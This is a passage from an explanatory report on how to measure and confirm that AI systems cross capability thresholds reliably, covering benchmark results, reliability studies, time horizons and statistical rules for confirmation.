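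Epoch AI guessed that all these existing models, rerun without limit, would together solve less than 70% of the problems. It started with the 57% they had already solved, then added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for further runs of the other models. Epoch AI had separately forecast that a single model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. It found this believable because models had already solved almost that many problems at least once.

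### What followed

Later results come from different sets of problems, which the table keeps apart:

| Problem set | Model | Score | Solved at least once by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, original (290 problems) | Best single run by October 2025 | 29% | 57% |
| Tiers 1–3, original | GPT-5.4 Pro, first half of 2026 | 50% | – |
| Tier 4, original (48 problems) | GPT-5 Pro, 2025 | 13% | 17% before this test |
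| Tier 4, original | GPT-5.4 Pro, first half of 2026 | 38% | – |
| Tier 4, revised (41 private problems) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 100% |

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the GPT-5.4 Pro scores. On Tiers 1–3, the model was still 20 points short of the forecast and below the 57% of problems that earlier models had collectively solved. On Tier 4, the hardest problems, it scored 38%, already more than double the share that any model had solved when Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro for *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

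GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems to score 38% on FrontierMath Tier 4. It solved only one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, so models had already solved at least 17 of the 18, some for the first time only a few months earlier. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI (55%) than on the others (25%).

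Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru. GPT-6 Astra then solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the new Tier 4, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in September that Astra had also solved the tier's last problem still unsolved by AI. Solving 40 of 41 problems is good evidence of a high success rate even from one run, because a model with an 80% success rate on every problem would solve at least 40 in only about one run in 800.

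Most of this progress came from problems that had not been solved before. Eight Tier 4 problems had a first success before the GPT-5 Pro test. Even if all eight stayed in the revised set, at least 32 of the 40 that Astra solved were first solved later. A few of these may have gone unsolved earlier because of mistakes in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems that had affected earlier scores.

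On FrontierMath, a first success was a good sign that later models would solve the same problem in an ordinary run, often within a year. The list of problems solved so far was a poor guide to how many problems those models would solve. The process has since started again on a harder set. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

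### Small gains in consistency over two years

The main evidence for a long delay comes from the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two settings, and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

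Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 research questions from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. If p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded, the consistency score for the task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 100% if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 36% if one attempt differs from the other four, and 4% if the attempts split three to two. The ten invented tasks in the first section would average 52%.

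Rabanser and colleagues combined measures of consistency, robustness, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. Models got better at stating an overall level of confidence that matched their success rate, but made little progress on consistency or on telling which of their own answers were wrong. The last weakness matters to users because a model that could flag its failures would be useful even if it failed often.

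A model that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 64% to zero, and returns to 64% only when the success rate reaches 90%. Part of the lag therefore comes from the measure itself, which the researchers designed to be independent of ability. This may also help explain why smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, a finding reported on the study's dashboard, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*. The dashboard's explanation is that larger models have more ways to approach a task.

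The lag also has to close as models approach a perfect score. A model that succeeds on 95% of attempts must have an average consistency of at least 81%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any OpenAI model in the study, solved about 87% of Lia and Dipta's everyday tasks on all four attempts. The Princeton result is better evidence about models that can solve many tasks but not dependably than about models near a perfect score. It also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

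### Reliability falls as tasks get longer

Models usually become reliable on short tasks while they are still having their first successes on long ones. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured the difference with 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They tested ten open-weight models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each model had three attempts at each task in each of two scaffolds. These are the success rates in the simpler scaffold:

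| Human working time | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% |

Models that did well on short tasks did not always do well on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but scored only 66.7% on the longest, well behind DeepSeek V3.

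The type of work mattered as much as its length. With partial credit counted, the average programming score fell from 90% on the shortest tasks to 44% on the longest, while the document processing score fell only from 74% to 71%. Some documents that take a person 45 minutes or more to process need only four to eight actions from an agent. A limit on how much text the agent could process in one attempt may also have cut some long attempts short, so part of the decline may not be due to the models themselves.

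If every step has the same chance of failing, success falls quickly with the number of steps. An agent that gets 95% of steps right completes 66% of eight-step tasks but only 19% of 32-step tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) therefore warns that passing tasks of typical benchmark length is almost no evidence of success on tasks twenty steps longer. Khanal and colleagues argue that the real decline is even steeper, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. Their averages don't fully support this, since they level off between the two groups of longest tasks.

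### How far the 80% date trails the 50% date

Time horizons give a rough way to calculate the delay. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon has to double about 2.5 times (log₂ 5.5 ≈ 2.5) to reach the current 50% horizon. That takes about 9 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest figures, or about 17 months at the older pace of one doubling every 7 months.

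The same curve gives longer delays for stricter requirements:

| Required success rate | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 90% | 3.9 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 95% | 5.2 | 19 months | 36 months |
| 99% | 8.1 | 29 months | 57 months |

The last row is only an illustration, because METR's tasks cannot be used to estimate performance at 99% reliability. That level may also be too strict for some work. Epoch AI notes that the people METR paid succeeded at only about half of the hour-long tasks, although the way they were paid led some to give up early.

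The table assumes that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. If the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months but the 80% horizon only every 4.5 months, the delay would start at 11 months and reach 14 a year later. The delay also depends on the ratio between the two horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, the delay would be 12 months at the table's faster pace and 23 at its slower one.

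Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a rough check. In early 2025 it had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes, a gap of two doublings. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time that year at about 135 days, so the 80% horizon should have taken about nine months to reach an hour. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026, so the actual delay was at most about a year. METR changed its tasks in between, which makes the comparison inexact.

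The pace of progress is hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra expected the leading 50% horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By November, METR was reporting horizons of about a working week. Faster progress shortens the time between the first success and reliable performance, just as faster warming shortens the time between the first year above 1.5 °C and lasting warming above that level.

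### Success rates inside OpenAI

Benchmarks consist of tasks that someone has prepared in advance, so the delay may be longer for ordinary work. OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete the research tasks that its own staff give them. These are the shares completed without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

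| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The figures don't measure improvement in the models alone, because researchers may also have changed what they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to hand over could account for some of the gain. But if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

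In September, before these figures came out, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with "under human direction", but a reader who pictured an intern working alone would have expected too much.

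### Do internal figures contradict the benchmarks?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with horizons based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates for the companies' own models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

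In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: that the index may not be the right measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The objection about Anthropic affects only the larger ratio, because the ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's models with its own internal results.

The objection about the index is stronger. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from a general index, not measured by METR. The estimate from METR's own results is roughly four to seven hours, which is still 20 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

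Task selection could explain much of the remaining difference. Developers can train models directly on tasks whose results a computer can check, as in most benchmarks. Newsroom America notes that such training is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it often is in research. Naam also says that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks. On this view, both sets of figures can be right, but a benchmark horizon doesn't show which office tasks an agent will do reliably.

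Impossible tasks matter most for the claim about growth. Some requests may lack necessary information or rest on an idea that cannot work, so no agent could complete them. If these made up more than a fifth of all requests, even a perfect agent would never reach an 80% success rate.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It fits METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks in each band as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. With no impossible tasks, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, which is one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon depends heavily on the share of tasks that are impossible:

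| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the rest, March | 80% horizon on the rest, October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes |

The first row supports Naam, because agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but hardly more dependable. In that row, the assumption that both horizons grow at the same pace is far from true. In the last row, the 80% horizon triples in seven months, about as fast as on METR's benchmark. All of these horizons are extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours, so their values in minutes are uncertain. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing success rates for shorter tasks and having people check a sample of the failures to see how many could have succeeded.

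## How to define a threshold so that a crossing can be confirmed

Part of the disagreement about OpenAI's agents exists because nobody settled in advance whether a request that no agent could complete counts as a failure. The six parts of a claim listed in the first section (system, tasks, attempts, statistic, cut-off and period) let someone else check it. To confirm a crossing, a tester also has to choose a confidence bound, arrange an independent repetition and say what would lead them to withdraw the claim.

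The table fills in these fields for an invented agent that handles refund requests for an online shop.

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System and scaffold | Version 4.1 of the model, pinned, in the shop's own scaffold with listed tools and settings | Crediting the model with what the scaffold did, or missing a silent update |
| Tasks and variants | Requests drawn at random from last year's, half of them reworded, a tenth with a tool fault | Treating success on easy or familiar requests as success on all of them |
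| Attempts and budget | One attempt at each of 299 requests, $2 each at most; crashes and refusals count as failures | Retrying until something works |
| Statistic | Share of requests that end with the right refund and the right message | Counting partial credit as completion |
| Reliability level | Above 99% | Deciding what "reliable" means after seeing the score |
| Confidence bound | The 95% lower bound must be above 99% | Accepting a lucky score just over the line |
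| Independent repetition | A second team repeats the test with new requests and its own grading | Relying on one team's errors or selective reporting |
| Persistence | 299 new requests every month; a new version starts again | Applying an old result to a changed system |
| Withdrawal | Seven or more failures in a month, test requests found in training data, or faulty grading | Keeping a claim after its evidence has gone |

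The shop needs stronger evidence to make the claim than to keep it. A system with a true success rate of exactly 99% would fail seven or more of 299 requests in only about 3% of months, so one or two failures do not end the claim. If making and keeping the claim required the same evidence, a system near the threshold would repeatedly gain and lose its status, as would have happened with the world's 1.5 °C threshold in 2024 and 2025.

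### How many successes are enough

If a system's success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is p^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above p, the tester needs enough successes to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

For a 99% threshold, the calculation gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 successes without a failure. Dividing 3 by the 1% failure rate gives a quick approximation of 300.

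A tester who allows some failures needs more attempts:

| Failures allowed | To show a rate above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The zero-failure test is the shortest, but it rejects many systems whose true rate is above the threshold. A system with a true rate of 99.5% would complete 299 attempts without a failure only 22% of the time, and one at 99.9% only 74% of the time. With 1,049 attempts and five failures allowed, those chances rise to 57% and 99.9%. The shop should use the longer test if it can, particularly since the second team has to get the same result.

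The tester also has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 299 attempts, sees one failure and then continues to 473 gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true success rate of exactly 99% would pass this two-step test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Why the tasks have to differ

Suppose the refund agent always handles 97% of requests correctly and always fails on the other 3%. If the tester picks one request at random and repeats it 299 times, the agent has a 97% chance of a perfect record. If the tester uses 299 different requests, the chance is about one in 9,000. Repeating one request can only show that the agent is reliable on that request.

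Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated a less extreme case in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They ran 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and got an average success rate of 48%. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points if the 400 attempts are treated as independent, but 7.3 points after accounting for the small number of tasks. With the larger error, the 400 attempts estimate the success rate on tasks of this kind only as precisely as single attempts at about 46 different tasks would.

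Repeating the same 20 tasks reduces the effect of luck in the run but not in the choice of tasks. Adding new tasks reduces both, so for a fixed number of attempts, trying each task once gives the most precise estimate of the overall success rate. Repetition is still necessary to distinguish tasks the system fails every time from tasks it fails occasionally. A claim that the agent exceeds 99% on every type of request, the kind of requirement Cover@τ counts, needs a separate 299 successes for each type.

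Different tasks can also be less independent than they look. Fifty requests made by changing the names in one template may all fail for the same reason, so the tester should treat them as closer to one task than to fifty.

### The hierarchical framework

Milletarì and Kundu of Microsoft organise a test into three levels: scenarios such as retail or banking, tasks within each scenario, and attempts at each task. Uncertainty at each level carries into the next. They applied this method to a Qwen model before and after further training, using a benchmark of five business scenarios with about 100 tasks each.

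The model's average success rate across five scenarios rose from about 52% to 61%. It was above 60% in three scenarios, but only 54.5% in consulting and 56.5% in insurance. If the five scenarios are treated as a sample of business work in general, their spread implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is too large for an average of 61% to confirm a crossing of 60%.

The individual tasks varied even more. In banking support, the average rose by 14.5 points, but the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls will be due to chance. Over the whole benchmark, pass@20 hardly changed while the estimates of pass^k rose, so the training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

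Milletarì and Kundu leave several parts of a threshold definition to the tester. They assume the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, and warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. They analyse one fixed agent, so their formulas don't cover updates or later months. They also don't choose a reliability level or measure how much harm a failure does.

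The usual estimate of the standard error is zero when every attempt succeeds, which matters for high thresholds because five successes out of five would look like certainty. The more sensible zero-failure calculation shows only that the success rate is above 55%.

### Reporting standards and official guidance

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers more of the fields in its 28 criteria. For full credit, a developer has to identify the model version, give uncertainty measures and the number of runs, and state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent. It also has to say what evidence would have overturned its conclusion and whether it registered that in advance.

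In one of their invented examples, the developer reports both the model's average over ten runs, 47.3%, and its best run, 68.8%.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three model reports with the standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all were published before the standard existed. None stated concretely what would have overturned its conclusions. All three included a version of the same virology test, but only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for it, and Google's left out the human scores that the other two included.

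The o3 report also shows that the format of a test can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. If the threshold had been 40%, both models would have crossed it in the first format, but only o3 in the second.

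STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy it while describing a poor test. It sets no minimum number of runs and no period for which a result remains valid. All three people who checked the reports had helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

In July 2026, official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommended several trials per task, a measure of uncertainty with every result, and a separate set of tasks for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggested adjusting prompts on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping 20–30% for the final test. On a 500-task benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 tasks. Even a perfect score on 150 would show only that the success rate is above 98%, so a claim of 99% needs a larger benchmark. The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents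 or the interpretation of results, which most disputes about crossings involve.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes two success rates, depending on which tasks a claim covers. *Benchmark accuracy* is the success rate on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is the success rate on the wider population of similar questions. In the paper's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator.

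Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the researchers behind the Princeton reliability study, argues that NIST's separate draft on running benchmarks treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, when repeated runs should be a basic requirement. It asks NIST to warn that a single run does not establish reliable capability. It also recommends stating whether a person will check the work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system that acts alone.

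The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI puts more weight on finding the most a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must elicit a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art, and match the resources that someone misusing it might have. Strong elicitation guards against missing a dangerous ability, but a success obtained this way does not show what an ordinary user will get. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also requires independent external evaluators, but it exempts models shown to be similarly safe to one that already complies and developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. A developer that uses either exemption may have nobody to fill in the field for independent repetition.

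### Writing a forecast question

Forecasters face the same choices, because a forecasting question needs a rule for deciding who was right. In 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus asked when the first "weakly general" AI system would be announced. One condition was that the system could "reliably" pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The question did not say what success rate counted as "reliably", and the Loebner contest was last held in 2019.

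Checking a leaderboard at one moment is a clear way to settle a bet, but it doesn't show whether a lead lasted. In 2025, the prediction market Polymarket ran monthly markets on which company had the best AI model. The answer depended on which company had the top score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, at noon on the last day of the month. A company could lead for 29 days, and bets on it would still lose if another company was ahead at that moment.

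Epoch AI's forecast that a single model would score 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026 is closer to a one-off crossing than a sustained one. Unless the forecaster limits the number of runs, a model that averages 68% could reach 70% in one lucky run. Even a clear numerical threshold can leave a crossing in dispute. For example, a question about whether AI would "win gold" at the 2025 mathematics olympiad would have needed rules on who could grade the proofs and whether matching a medal score counted as winning.

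The Turing test condition could be a separate question: "Before 1 January 2029, will an AI system pass a text-only Turing test on these terms?"

- The developer names one model version, with its prompt and scaffold, before the test. Nobody changes them or helps the system during it.
- Each interrogator chats with the system and a person at the same time for 15 minutes, then chooses which is human.
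- The interrogators are 300 members of the public and 300 people with a day's training in spotting AI. Each judges one game, and every game counts, including any that the system breaks off.
- The statistic is the share of games in which the interrogator chooses the AI. In each group, the 95% lower bound must be above 40%, which takes at least 135 games out of 300.
- A second organisation repeats the test on the same version within six months, with new interrogators and the same pass mark.
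- The question resolves "yes" if the system passes both tests before the deadline, and "no" otherwise. The organisers publish the date of each pass.
- A pass does not count if an audit finds that interrogators knew which participant was the AI, or that anyone left out games.

A system that interrogators could not tell from a person would be chosen as the human in 50% of games, giving it a 96% chance of passing in each group and about an 86% chance of passing all four times. A small test would make passing harder under this rule because the lower bound would be further below the score, whereas it made passing easier under Jones and Bergen's rule.

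The choice of 40% is still a judgement, and someone could reasonably prefer 45%, but forecasters would know which event they were predicting. GPT-5's 59% in 15-minute games suggests that the public would be the easier group.

### Two dates for each crossing

A report can give both the date a system first exceeded the threshold and the date it met the full rule for a confirmed crossing. With the first date, the tester should give the number of attempts made up to then. The US weather service makes a similar distinction, with separate rules for current El Niño conditions and for its historical list.

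The UK institute's cyberattack test shows how this would work with a reliability level of 50%. The first score above that level came in May 2026, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The 95% lower bound on its success rate was only 30%, so the crossing would not yet have a confirmation date. If the model kept succeeding 60% of the time, about 80 attempts would be enough to confirm the crossing. That confirmation would apply only to this simulation, not to attacks on other networks.

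Once a pinned version has met the rule, the tester can reasonably date the crossing back to that version's release, because the system has not changed since. The IPCC similarly dates a crossing to the middle of a 20-year period. The tester should still report the confirmation date, so that readers can see when the crossing became known.

### Objections to waiting for confirmation

Recording both the first exceedance and the later confirmation lets different decisions depend on different dates. A developer can add safeguards at the first exceedance, or earlier if it uses an early-warning margin, while a buyer can wait for confirmation before letting the system work alone. If only the confirmed date were used, waiting for it could delay a response to a dangerous capability, though confirmation may take only a few days for one fixed version.

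The amount of work is harder to avoid. If each task takes a person eight hours, one person would need almost 2,400 hours to do 299 of them for comparison. Testing weak systems takes less work, because under a zero-failure rule the tester can stop at the first failure, which for a system with a 90% success rate comes on the tenth attempt on average. For long tasks, it is often more practical to test for a lower reliability level, since 14 successes without a failure are enough to show a success rate above 80%. The tester should then claim only 80%, even if every attempt succeeded.

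Developers may replace a model before anyone has confirmed its result. In that case, the record should keep the first crossing and mark it as unconfirmed. The successor needs its own test, because it can score higher on average and still be worse at some tasks. Someone making a claim about AI in general could require two successive versions, or models from two developers, to pass, which takes longer but would support a broader conclusion.

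Repeated testing also gives the questions more chances to leak into training data. The simplest defence is to use new tasks for each confirmation, although the tester then has to show that they are as hard as the old ones. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes another approach, which Google tried on a Gemini Flash Lite model with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and other partners. The test ran in a secure computing environment where Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. This would let a tester reuse confidential questions more safely, but it can't help with questions that are already public, and it doesn't show that the questions resemble real work.

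The most fundamental objection is that AI capability may not have a scale on which a cut-off means much. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal intervals, as the Celsius scale does, where each extra degree is the same amount hotter. A ten-point gain on a benchmark may reflect a small improvement at one part of the scale and a huge one at another. If time horizons did have equal intervals, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. One could conclude that any threshold at 50%, 80% or 99% is arbitrary.

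The argument is strong against thresholds on the speed of progress. Anthropic's doubling criterion, as METR measured it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress in 2024 as in 2026. Lewis points out that the size of a point depends on an assumption about how benchmark scores relate to ability. A different assumption could change the measured acceleration even if the models stayed the same.

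This objection has less force against a threshold on defined tasks. Lewis accepts that measurements can usually put models in order, and a tester needs only to know whether a success rate is above or below the line. That line can be based on how the model will be used. If each correct refund by a shop's AI agent saves the shop $1 and each wrong one costs it $50, the agent is worth using only when it succeeds on more than 50 out of 51 requests, or about 98%. The cut-off depends on the shop's costs, so another shop would have a different one. It doesn't show where "general" ability begins, and a headline should not suggest that it does.

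### Sentences that match the evidence

These examples use results from earlier sections, the ten invented tasks and the invented refund agent:

| Evidence | Accurate sentence |
|---|---|
| A first success | "Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so." |
| One run | "In its only run so far, the system scored 50% on these ten tasks, and chance typically moves such a score by about 11 points." |
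| The best of several runs | "The system's best score in five runs was 70%, and its average was 56%." |
| Success with retries | "With five attempts at each task, the system solved nine of the ten at least once." |
| Success every time | "The system solved three of the ten tasks on all five attempts." |
| A time horizon | "METR estimates that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes, and 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks." |
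| A safety threshold the developer cannot rule out | "The developer has not shown that the model is over the threshold, but it is adding safeguards because it cannot rule that out." |
| A confirmed crossing | "Version 4.1 handled 299 of 299 different refund requests correctly, which puts its success rate on such requests above 99% with 95% confidence. A second team got the same result with new requests." |
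| A lapsed claim | "Version 4.1 passed the test in June. The shop has since replaced it, and nobody has tested the new version." |
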